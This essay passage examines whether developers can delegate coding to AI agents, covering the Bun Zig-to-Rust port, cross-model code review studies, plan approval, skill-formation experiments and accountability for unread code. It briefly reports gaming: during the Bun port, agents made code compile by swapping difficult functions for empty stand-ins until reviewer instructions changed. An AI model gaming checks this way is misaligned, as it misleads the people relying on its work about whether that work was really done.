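Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many mistakes in handling memory. The translation started with 535,496 lines of Zig, took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun, works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used Claude for the translation.

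The agents had an unusually good standard for correctness, because the new program was supposed to behave like the old one and anybody could compare the two. The existing tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so they could run against both versions. They made more than a million checks on each of the three main operating systems. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on every platform, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

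Two more Claude agents reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but none of the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught serious mistakes, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. At one stage, agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped within a few hours.

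The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), which the team has since repaired. In one, the code that added a file to a list was inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the released program, so the file was never added, although the version that developers use for testing worked correctly. In another, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original often used 2,048, so large projects ran out of room for file names.

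Nineteen regressions is very few for a change of over a million lines, though users may find more. But Sumner did read some of the code. He read the translation guide, monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side.

If the shop were moving an old refund system to a new language, it could copy this approach by running both systems on last year's orders and comparing every payment. A new feature has no earlier version to compare against, so somebody has to write the standard first.

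### A platform with a home-made standard

The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had no such original. Its operator had no training in software engineering and couldn't have judged the code by reading it. Agents built tools for scheduling, payroll and note-taking, along with backups and access control. The operator approved the approach to each feature, a separate Claude agent reviewed the code, and the operator tried the result on a private copy of the system before releasing it. Models from several companies gave independent advice on difficult decisions. The agents had no access to production data.

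The operator also didn't trust a test just because it passed, and first made the system fail on purpose to see whether the test detected the failure. The shop could usefully do the same by removing the reference number from its retry loop and confirming that a test then fails.

To find gaps in the checks, the researchers compared them with four security references that nobody had consulted while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%), leaving 15 with no check. That is a good result for someone without training, but "covered" means only that a check existed.

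Several checks were also misleading. Some backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks had stopped and the other 90 passed, it would have shown 100%. In the most serious case, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as failed and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

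All these faults were in places the operator couldn't see. The operator could judge how a page behaved by trying it out, but knew about backups and audits only through reports from other software. The shop would have the same difficulty with refunds, because a dashboard could count 500 successful refunds without showing that 12 customers had received theirs twice.

A programmer who read the monitors' code might have noticed the flaws, but the surest way to check a backup is to restore it and open the files. The case shows that added checks need verifying too, though with one operator, one platform and no comparison group, it can't show how common such failures are. Bun's developers could rely on tests from before the port, while this operator often improved the tests after something had gone wrong.

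### When the same model writes and reviews

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about this. These reviews mostly seem to supplement human review, since 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. Only 22% said their organisations track how many defects reach production, so most wouldn't know if the arrangement was failing.

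A reviewer may miss the same things as the author. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they always miss the same faults, so the second review adds nothing. Monperrus accepts that models from one family may share blind spots, and recommends using several different models.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer catches more errors, using 30 pieces of AI-generated work with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had made the work, found 42.7% of the errors when it reviewed everything twice in fresh sessions. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

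The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Claude found 56 on its own and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, together they would have found about 96, but they found only 85, evidently because some errors are hard for both.

The retry loop resembles what Song calls a recoverability gap, where a program doesn't recover properly when something goes wrong. A single Claude review found 19% of these gaps, and GPT-5.4 found 34% when it also had the original request. These numbers are probably out of date because newer models are better. Only a third of the material was code, and a program decided which errors each review had found. On code alone, Claude's reviews of its own work scored slightly higher than the other models'. But Song cites Kim and colleagues, who found that the errors of larger and more accurate models are more alike. Better models may therefore miss fewer faults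 but be more likely to miss the same ones.

A different reviewer can also do damage. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running GPT-5.5, solve 116 programming problems and then review each other's answers and their own:

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
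| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Codex improved its own programs, so a model's review of its own code can help. But when it reviewed Claude's code, it broke more programs than it fixed. The reviewers couldn't run anything and had to return a complete program, which may have encouraged needless rewriting. An agent that only comments, or has to prove its finding with a failing test, would do less harm.

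Clinton says Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents don't share biases and blind spots. Their different instructions and contexts probably help, as they seem to have done for Bun, but Song's results give some reason to doubt that different instructions alone are enough. Adding a reviewer from a second model family is a sensible precaution, provided it reviews well. It won't help much if neither model has been told what the shop wants.

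### Which faults can go unread

The third premise holds for some implementation faults and fails for others. What matters is whether anything other than the code establishes the right behaviour, whether a check really exercises it, and how much harm a missed fault would do. For the shop, this gives roughly the following:

| Fault | What could catch it without reading the code | Can the code go unread? |
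|---|---|---|
| Refunds appear in the wrong order | A simple test, or anyone who looks at the page | Yes |
| The refund email is confusing | Somebody reading a sample | Yes |
| A translated refund system pays different amounts | Running the old and new systems on past orders | Mostly, if the orders include unusual cases |
| The 30 days start on the wrong date | A test with an expected answer from the shop | Yes, if a person checks that answer |
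| A new module repeats the 30-day rule | A search for duplicate code, though it may miss a reworded copy | For a while, if the module is small and easy to replace |
| A lost reply leads to a double refund | A simulated payment company that loses replies | No, unless someone has seen the test catch this fault |
| The cache shows one customer another's refund | A test that opens the page as two customers in turn | No, unless someone has seen the test catch this fault |

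The last two could still go wrong in a way that the tests don't cover. A developer reading the code or a good AI reviewer may notice such a case, but neither will do so reliably. Where a single miss would send money to the wrong person or expose private data, the shop should have both check the code. That code is a small part of the refund feature, perhaps a few dozen lines, so a developer can read it even if there isn't time to read everything.

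## Whether approving a plan means understanding the system

A test can catch the double refund only if somebody has already thought of the payment company losing a reply. If developers no longer read most of the code, whoever decides the architecture has to foresee such failures. The fourth premise of the case for delegating implementation is that this person understands enough of the system. But when an agent drafts the plan, deciding the architecture can mean only approving a document. A person might approve the plan without understanding what it would do, and years of approving plans might not prepare them to judge the next one.

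### Four ways to settle a plan

Suppose an agent's plan for the refund feature includes the step "subtract the refund from the order total". With this design, the shop can't tell a year later how much it refunded or why. Whether a developer catches the problem depends on what they know and what they do with the plan.

| What the developer does | What they must know for it to be a decision | How it can fall short |
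|---|---|---|
| Writes the plan | Where the shop keeps its orders, which parts of the system read them, and what the business will later ask about refunds | The plan says only "store the refund", and the agent picks the place |
| Chooses between plans | How the consequences differ, and whether a better option is missing | Both plans subtract from the order total and differ only in which file does it |
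| Amends a plan | How the changed step works, and which other steps depend on it | The developer corrects 14 days to 30 and reads no further |
| Accepts a plan unchanged | Enough to have noticed a serious flaw if there was one | The plan reads well and the developer has a meeting |

In all four cases, the developer has made a decision only if they would have acted differently had the plan been worse. Writing the plan comes closest to guaranteeing this, because nobody can write down where refunds go without picking a place. Accepting a plan takes the least effort but needs nearly as much knowledge as writing one. The bad step contains no false statement, so to notice what is missing, the developer has to know that the accountant asks for refund totals every January.

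Anthropic advises developers to ask Claude which options it passed over. This takes a minute and can let them choose a plan rather than just accept one. Claude might mention a separate table of refunds and explain why some shops keep one. A developer who understands that explanation has learned something about the system, and so may end up better informed than if they had written the plan alone. This still depends on the developer asking and the agent raising the right option.

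### How experienced developers plan with agents

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Ruanqianqian Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers had chosen, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 others, whom they found through AI-related projects on GitHub. Everyone had at least three years of professional experience, and the survey respondents averaged almost 13 years. The research took place between August and October 2025.

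Eleven of the 13 were building features, and the other two were only debugging. Eight of the eleven wrote their own plans, two revised an agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. None simply accepted an agent's plan, but a researcher was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The developers also approved work a few steps at a time. Two of them built plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but never let it carry out more than six at once. The typical developer gave the agent about two steps per prompt. Working this way gave them many chances to find out if the plan was wrong.

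Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change, and all nine were working in fields they knew. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the coding and didn't necessarily read the code it wrote. Instead they watched the agent's decisions and the running program, and two refused dependencies the agent tried to install. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing architecture.

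These habits make it hard to tell how much the planning contributed. Of the eleven developers who controlled the plan, eight also reviewed every change, one wrote the code, and only two relied on the plan and the program's behaviour. The study therefore shows that experienced developers take planning seriously, but it provides little evidence on whether someone who only plans would continue to understand the system.

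In the survey, 28 respondents said agents were good at following a well-defined plan, and 2 disagreed. Respondents were more divided on high-level planning, such as designing a system, for which 13 found agents suitable and 23 did not. Some of the 13 probably meant that agents could help them think, not that they would hand over the planning entirely. One respondent said agents helped to avoid blind spots but didn't let them plan alone, and one of the observed developers had asked the agent to challenge his proposal.

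Respondents were less favourable about using agents for business logic and other work that needs knowledge of the field, with 2 in favour and 15 against. Twelve said that agents couldn't replace human expertise or decisions, and nobody said they could. Newer models may have changed some of these opinions, as the researchers expected. But 65 of the 99 respondents also said their own expertise was critical to using agents well, and a better model doesn't obviously remove the need for knowledge of the business, such as what a shop's accountant wants from the software.

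### Why people reject more plans than commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command. An optimistic reading is that people save their judgement for decisions that matter. If so, developers already divide their attention roughly as they would under the proposal to keep the architecture and delegate the rest.

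They may well do so, but other explanations fit too. Plans are rarer than permission requests, so people have less chance to get used to approving them. Most commands are harmless, so approving them is usually correct. A first plan based on a vague request is more likely to need changing than a command to run the tests. And people who ask for a plan presumably want to check it.

Rejection rates also don't show how often people step in. If a session contained one plan and 60 permission requests, the average user would reject 0.39 plans and 1.8 commands, so they would overrule the agent more often on commands than on plans.

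A rejection may also be only a request for revision. Anthropic doesn't define the term or say how many plans it counted. Suppose users rejected 39 of 100 plans, and each rejected plan was revised until the user accepted it. The 61 accepted plans then represent 61 tasks. If no task had more than one rejection, users accepted the first draft in 22 of them. If 13 tasks had three rejections each, users accepted the first draft in the other 48. The same 39% rejection rate could therefore mean that users accepted about a third of first drafts, or almost four-fifths.

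The evidence that people aren't paying attention is better for commands. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones overall. Nobody seems to have run such a test with plans, though a researcher could slip the order-total step into one and count how many developers objected. Until someone does, the 39% shows only that people often want something different from what the agent proposed, which may be a better place to store refunds or a different button colour.

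### Two experiments on understanding

A developer who approves plans this month will need to understand the system next month, after agents have changed it. Two experiments measured what people understood after AI helped them with code. No participants approved a plan, so the experiments test the fourth premise only indirectly.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students had up to 50 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them what would follow.

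The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Then everyone answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory:

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the page if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

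Agent users averaged about 67% across the four types, and chatbot users averaged about 84%. Guessing would give 50% on the second type, so the agent users could barely recognise their own programs.

Supporters of the fourth premise could fairly reply that an architect doesn't need to recognise a line of code or remember a function's name. The last row supports this reply, since agent users were just as good at predicting how the page would behave, though the researchers suspect those questions may have been too easy. The third row is harder to dismiss, because knowing what each part is for is close to what a person needs to judge whether a plan puts new work in the right place.

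Next, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their own pages, such as a reset button and a new way to win. This time everyone used the limited chatbot. The students who had used the agent started with better code but scored only about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the better code raised their scores by about 18 points and that their weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. This breakdown is less certain than the comparison of scores, because the researchers assigned the tools at random but couldn't assign understanding. Most professionals would have an agent available for the second task, so the result matters most when the agent is stuck or unavailable.

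How students used the agent seemed to matter. The 25 who pasted the requirements into the prompt averaged 65% on the questions, while the 9 who turned them into technical instructions averaged 74%. Some students did both, and the two groups had scored similarly on an earlier test of web programming. This is the closest either experiment comes to comparing people who write a plan with people who pass one along. Students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, still below the average for chatbot users, while those who accepted them automatically averaged 62%. However, the file-by-file group had also known more to begin with.

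In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could consult a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and wasn't significantly faster. The largest difference was on debugging questions, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. It describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group did worse at every level of experience.

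Some ways of using the assistant lowered scores much less than others. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%, the highest of these groups. The groups were tiny and people chose their own methods, so the differences may partly reflect how curious they were.

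Goedecke points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that about half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code, and that excluding them, the AI group was 25% faster. The retypers scored as badly as the people who copied and pasted. People apparently learn from writing code only when they have to work it out, so it remains possible that they would also learn from working out a plan.

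Goedecke also argues that learning less from each task needn't mean learning less overall. A developer who learns 75% as much per task but completes twice as many tasks learns one and a half times as much. This could suit an architect, who needs to know a little about many parts. But it helps less when a decision depends on knowing one part in depth. A developer who knows the order page and the payments module only slightly won't know what happens when a reply goes missing. Goedecke doubts that anything really replaces working through a codebase slowly, and suggests that developers may need to set aside time to study theirs, perhaps a fifth of the week.

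*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern in other controlled experiments, where AI often improves people's immediate results but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. It also warns that this doesn't prove AI is eroding skills across the workforce. Companies' data on AI use records the work people complete, not what they learn, and both experiments on code lasted only an hour or two.

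### Naur and the program in the programmer's head

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) gives a reason to expect the damage to last. Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, which he called a theory of the program, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. A person has a theory in this sense if they can do the work and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

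Naur thought a programmer with the theory can do more than the documents allow. They can explain how each part of the program relates to the real world, such as why the shop's 30 days run from delivery. They can justify each part, including the reference number on a retry. When somebody wants a change, they can see how it resembles something the program already does. If the shop wants to offer exchanges, for example, they might see that an exchange is a refund followed by a new order. Naur thought nobody could reduce this sense of similarity to rules, any more than they could write rules for recognising a face.

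His main example is close to a modern plan review. Group A had written a compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. B had the full code, a lot of documentation and a contract for A's advice, and it sent its proposed designs to A for review. In several major cases, B had ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and had proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives that used what was already there.

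Because the reviewers had built the compiler, plan approval caught mistakes that would have lasted for years. An agent that starts each session by reading the code and its documentation is roughly in B's position, and an experienced developer who reviews its plan is in A's. This is good evidence for the fourth premise as long as the reviewer knows the system as well as A knew the compiler.

Later, other programmers took over the compiler without A's help. After about ten years, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made the structure useless. Naur would call such a program dead, even though it still runs, because the people who had its theory have gone. If the only developer in the shop who knows the payments module leaves, their replacement can approve plans for it the next morning but, like B, will lack its theory.

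Two recent works dispute Naur's view that documents can't carry a theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that because agents remember nothing between sessions, a program's theory has to live outside them, mainly in the code, where people can also inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) presents a programming environment built on the idea that well-written prose can convey the theory very effectively.

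They have a point, because Naur's evidence consists of a couple of stories from industry, and B's members may simply not have read the documentation closely enough, whereas an agent can read all of it in a minute. A sentence like "keep every refund as its own record, because the accountant needs the reasons" would let almost anyone reject the order-total plan. But somebody has to foresee that the reason will matter and write it down. The code can't supply it, because code shows what the program does, not whether anyone intended it. If the refund function counts 30 days from the order when it should count from the delivery, reading the code more carefully won't reveal the mistake. Ghimire and Damian also found that written rules don't always match the code.

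Naur went further and said that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. That looks too strong now that a developer can question an agent about any line. He also warned that the rebuilt theory may differ from the original. This problem is more serious, because a plausible explanation of *why* the code looks as it does can be wrong without anyone noticing.

Naur advised throwing the old program away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh. With agents, that takes far less work than it did in 1985. But Naur wanted the team to rewrite the program so that they would understand it, and they won't gain much understanding if an agent does the rewriting.

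### Bainbridge and the operator who only watches

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reached a similar conclusion from chemical plants and aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires good knowledge of the process. People develop that knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and it becomes harder to recall the less they use it. Automation therefore removes the practice people need to be able to take over.

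Monitoring the computer is no easier, because its designers installed it to make better decisions than the operator, yet they expect the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this an impossible task and thought the operator could only assess whether the decisions seemed "acceptable". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point, saying that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for.

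Developers who approve plans also get feedback slowly. A developer who writes a faulty function may see a test fail within a minute, but one who approves the order-total plan learns of the problem when the accountant calls in January. By then they have approved a hundred other plans and may not remember this one. Quick prototypes help with some decisions, such as the layout of the refund page, but they wouldn't reveal the missing records.

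The comparison with industrial plants is limited because an operator may have seconds to respond, while a developer can spend an afternoon on a plan and ask the agent to explain it. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for the plant before taking control, and a developer can prepare similarly before approving a plan. Her argument applies most directly to the developer on call, who has to respond quickly when refunds start failing.

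She also noticed that automated plants were benefiting from the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The same may be true of software. The 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues watched had a median of nine years' professional experience, most of it from before coding agents existed. They had learned by writing code, so their success at steering agents doesn't show that someone who starts by approving plans will develop the same judgement.

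Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, a developer could occasionally build a feature without an agent, or write their own plan for refunds before opening the agent's draft. Bainbridge expected the most successful automation to require the most operator training, because operators would rarely have to step in.

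### Whether managers need to understand the work

Managers direct work they couldn't do themselves. Schluntz made this point about chief technology officers, and a hospital director can approve a new wing without knowing how to calculate the load on a beam. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare operator who approved approaches for software she could not have written, and the software worked well enough to run a practice. A person can therefore understand something well enough to direct it without being able to build it.

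A manager who approves a plan without understanding the details usually has specialists who do. On a software team, the engineer who wrote the plan can explain it, remembers why the team rejected another design last year, and may refuse to build something foolish. If the plan's author is an agent with no memory of that decision, and the approver knows the system only from earlier plans, then perhaps nobody understands the system.

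Better agents could narrow this gap. Written records can give an agent some of the continuity it lacks, and it can criticise its own plan when asked. If it became as reliable as a good engineer, the approver would be in much the same position as any other manager. But managers learn whom to trust by seeing how people's work turns out over years. For now, a company that switches to a new model every few months has to keep restarting that process.

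Managers also tend to decide different things, such as whether refunds are worth building, who pays the postage and how much the shop should spend. These decisions require knowledge of the business but not of database tables. The comparison therefore better supports people who control the goals and leave the rest to agents, as StrongDM's team does, than those who claim to control the architecture. Naur also wanted the programmer to be a manager, but one who had the theory of the program.

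The fourth premise therefore describes many experienced developers today reasonably well. They know their systems because they built them, and they rewrite or argue with an agent's plan before approving it. The premise fits much less well when someone accepts drafts about a system they know only from earlier drafts. The shop's owner can decide that the 30 days start at delivery, but deciding where to record a refund requires knowing which other parts of the system read the orders. If agents built those parts too, the developer may have to read some code before approving the plan.

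## What a person needs in order to be accountable

Suppose the refund feature goes live and 12 customers each receive £80 instead of £40 over the next year. The shop's owner asks the developer who designed the feature what went wrong. The developer can draw the payments module, explain why no other module may contact the payment company, and point to the table where the shop records refunds. But the developer doesn't know why the code issued each of these refunds twice. This developer knows enough to be accountable for the system, according to the fifth premise of the case for delegating implementation. Whether that is true depends on what the owner means by "accountable".

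### Cause, answerability, blame and liability

The owner might be asking any of four questions:

| The owner's question | Name for it | Must the person understand the retry loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Whose decisions led to the double payments? | Causing the fault | No |
| Who has to explain and justify what the code did, and can they? | Answerability | Yes, or they must have had good reason to trust it |
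| Who did something wrong? | Blame | No, though not knowing about it is sometimes an excuse |
| Who has to pay? | Liability | No |

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that "accountability" had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed narrowing it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor has to answer to. The actor must explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but the definition fits a shop well enough. The developer is the actor, the owner is the forum, and the consequence might be that the developer can no longer release payment code alone.

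By this definition, a record of who approved what isn't accountability, because nobody has to answer for anything until somebody reads the record and asks. Controlling the architecture isn't accountability either. Bovens treats control as broader, because people can exercise it beforehand through orders and rules, while accountability concerns what somebody has already done. A developer who tells an agent which modules may contact the payment company has controlled the agent but hasn't yet explained anything to anyone.

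Being obliged to explain code also doesn't make a person able to explain it. The owner could require a developer to answer for code that nobody has read, but the developer would explain it poorly. The fifth premise is interesting only as a claim about ability, because a company can impose the obligation on anyone.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum raised a different worry, that nobody would answer for a harm at all. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts, she borrowed Joel Feinberg's idea that people are to blame for a harm when their faulty actions caused it, and she described four barriers to accepting that blame. Many people work on a program, so it is hard to trace the harm to one of them. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable. People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. And software companies use their terms of service to deny responsibility.

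Coding agents make most of this worse. The double refund looks like an ordinary bug, and "the AI wrote it" is the excuse that Collina expects to become acceptable. The company that made the agent becomes another contributor, and if its terms disclaim responsibility, the shop may have no one to recover its £480 from.

Liability can be separate from all the rest. A court might order the shop to compensate a customer even though nobody there behaved badly, and a developer can be seriously at fault without owing anyone money.

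### Who is to blame for the double refund

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, was able to know and consider the likely consequences, and acted freely. The knowledge condition excuses people who could not have known, but not those who could have looked and didn't. A developer who never opened the refund code therefore has to explain why it was reasonable not to.

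Suppose three developers worked on the feature. One set the architecture, another asked the agent to write the refund function, and the third approved the pull request without comment.

The architect had some control, because they could have required every payment request to carry a reference number. Horthy wants people to settle this sort of detail before an agent starts. Whether the architect should have known depends on their experience, since lost replies are familiar mainly to people who work with payments. If the architect wrote down that no order may ever be refunded twice and the other two ignored it, the architect did much of what the role requires, although they might also have asked for a test.

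The developer who prompted the agent had the most control. They chose what to ask for, saw the result before anyone else, and could have kept questioning the agent until they were satisfied. They may not have known about the loop, but it was a few lines long and on their screen. I would put the largest share of the blame on them, with some allowance for a new employee who was copying how the rest of the team worked.

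The approver could have stopped the change, so they formally had as much control as anyone, but their practical control depended on their workload. With three hours to review 40 pull requests, they had four and a half minutes for each, including the time needed to work out what the change was for. Even a careful reader might have missed the problem without knowing how the payment company handles a repeated request. But approving the change without opening it would have been wrong even if the code had been perfect, because it misled colleagues, who took the approval to mean that somebody had checked.

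These judgements depend on who could have found out about the loop, and how easily, and depend little on who understood the architecture. Leaving the implementation to an agent therefore doesn't excuse anyone for faults in it, unless they had good reason to think something else would catch those faults.

A manager may also have rewarded merged pull requests and given no credit for reading them, as with the target that He and colleagues studied. That manager never saw the refund code but had far more say than the approver over those four and a half minutes.

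A failure with many contributors can still be someone's fault, though the owner may be tempted to think otherwise. The usual example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the design, and weak follow-up of earlier accident reports. The investigators found it hard to blame a single person, since the mistakes might not have been fatal without one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't mean nobody was responsible, because many of those involved could have acted differently.

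Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it picks, or each person for their own contribution. Bovens finds individual accountability the fairest way to pass judgement, because the consequences are in proportion to what each person did. It also takes the most work, because somebody has to find out who did what. The shop can combine approaches. Customers should be able to complain to the shop without knowing who prompted the agent, and the owner can then work out each person's share of the responsibility.

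### Signing for code that nobody read

Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a case where an automated system fails and the person nearest to it takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Bodkin and colleagues summarise Elish's idea as a person being accountable for a system they cannot understand or control.

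A signature on an unread change sometimes creates one. If the approver had a free afternoon and the change was ten lines long, they were simply careless. It is different if they had to approve 40 changes by Friday, could not refuse any without missing a target, and then heard after the double refunds that their name was on the code. The company would have shipped code faster because nobody read it, and would also have a person to blame. To tell these cases apart, the owner would need to know whether the approver had the time and knowledge to judge the change, and whether refusing it would have had consequences for them.

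When someone approves a change without understanding it, the owner can still see from the signature whom to ask first, so Bodkin and colleagues go slightly too far in calling such approval meaningless. But it may be worse than meaningless for everyone else, who will assume that a person with some understanding of the change thought it was safe.

In *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, Greiler, who has advised companies on code review for more than ten years, says she now sees two separate failures. In "surrender", reviewers still believe in review but cannot keep up, so they skim, stop asking for smaller changes, or let code through unread. She quotes one developer who wrote on Reddit, "Since I can't stop caring, I simply removed myself." In "exploitation", the author hasn't seriously checked the code, and the reviewer is the first person to try to understand it.

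Surrender is a shortage of capacity, and Greiler stresses that it happens to careful people on good teams. She cites a report by Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, based on data from 22,000 developers. Where AI adoption was higher, median review times were up by about 440% and merges without any review by about 31%. Salesforce noticed something more telling. Its pull requests regularly grew past 1,000 lines, yet the time people spent reviewing the largest ones levelled off or fell, which the company took as a sign that reviewers could no longer engage with them properly. (Most of these figures come from companies with something to sell, as Greiler warns.)

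If the double refund was approved because of surrender, the approver had little real control, and most of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload. If it was approved because of exploitation, more of the blame belongs to the developer who prompted the agent and passed the result on unread. Often both are involved. The author expects the reviewer to read the code, while the reviewer assumes the author already has. Both assumptions were reasonable by the standards of five years ago.

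Greiler is careful about the accusation, because reviewers usually can't tell how much work an author has done. Polished code might come from a day of carefully steering an AI or from pasting in one ticket. An inexperienced author may also have tried hard but not known what to check, in which case they need teaching more than blame. Her remedy is to have authors show their own checks before the change reaches a colleague. For refunds, the author could attach the result of a test with lost replies and a sentence on what they read and what they didn't. The author would need only a few minutes, and the approver would know where to look.

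### Trusting an agent like another team

An obvious objection to this emphasis on reading is that every developer is accountable for systems full of code they have never seen, including the operating system, the database and the payment company's software. Nobody expects the shop's developer to read the database's code before answering for the order page. Willison's comparison between agents and another team's image-resizing service relies on the same fact.

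I think this is the best argument for the fifth premise, and it shows that accountability can't require reading everything. But something has to justify the trust. We trust another team because of its reputation, and Willison concedes that an agent doesn't have one. An agent also can't take accountability for what it has done, and Willison says he feels guilty about using its unreviewed code in production.

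The agent's track record and its seller's concern for its own reputation give some reason to expect good code on average. However, the seller answers for the model in general, not for the shop's refund function. The resizing service has a team who know it, fix it when it breaks, and hear about faults from its other users, so that team answers for some of the work the shop hands over. An agent wrote the refund function this morning, and the shop is its only user, so the shop has to answer for all of it.

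Willison suggests asking whether anybody has really used the software, as a partial substitute for reputation. An agent can produce a repository with a hundred commits, a beautiful readme and thorough tests in half an hour, so these no longer show that anyone took care. Two weeks of daily use is more convincing. That would test the refund page well, but it could easily miss a fault in the retry loop. If 12 replies go missing in a year, there is about a 63% chance that none will go missing during a two-week trial.

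*Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026) defends something close to the fifth premise without relying on reputation. Osmani argues that agents can make choices within a policy, but "they cannot inherit the consequences". Agents run the inner loop of investigating, writing and checking code. Engineers own an outer loop, in which they set constraints, sample the output, look at the evidence and decide whether to ship. They don't have to read everything, but somebody must be able to explain what changed, why it was safe, and what will happen if they are wrong.

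This standard is demanding. Suppose the owner asks why the refund feature was safe to release. "We simulated 10,000 refunds with lost replies, and nobody got back more than they had paid" is a good answer, even if no person read the retry loop. "All the tests passed" is not enough unless the developer knows what the tests covered. A developer who knows only the architecture may not know that the code retries, so they would have no reason to ask for evidence like the simulation.

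Finding out afterwards isn't enough either. With an agent's help, the developer could probably explain the double refund within ten minutes of hearing about it, but they can justify the decision to release the feature only by what they knew at the time. So the fifth premise seems to be false as stated. A developer can answer for code they haven't read if they know, or have evidence about, how it behaves in the cases that could do serious harm, but that is knowledge of the implementation.

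### What the Linux kernel and EU law require

Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, accept changes from many outside contributors. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, a policy in the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents from adding this line. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

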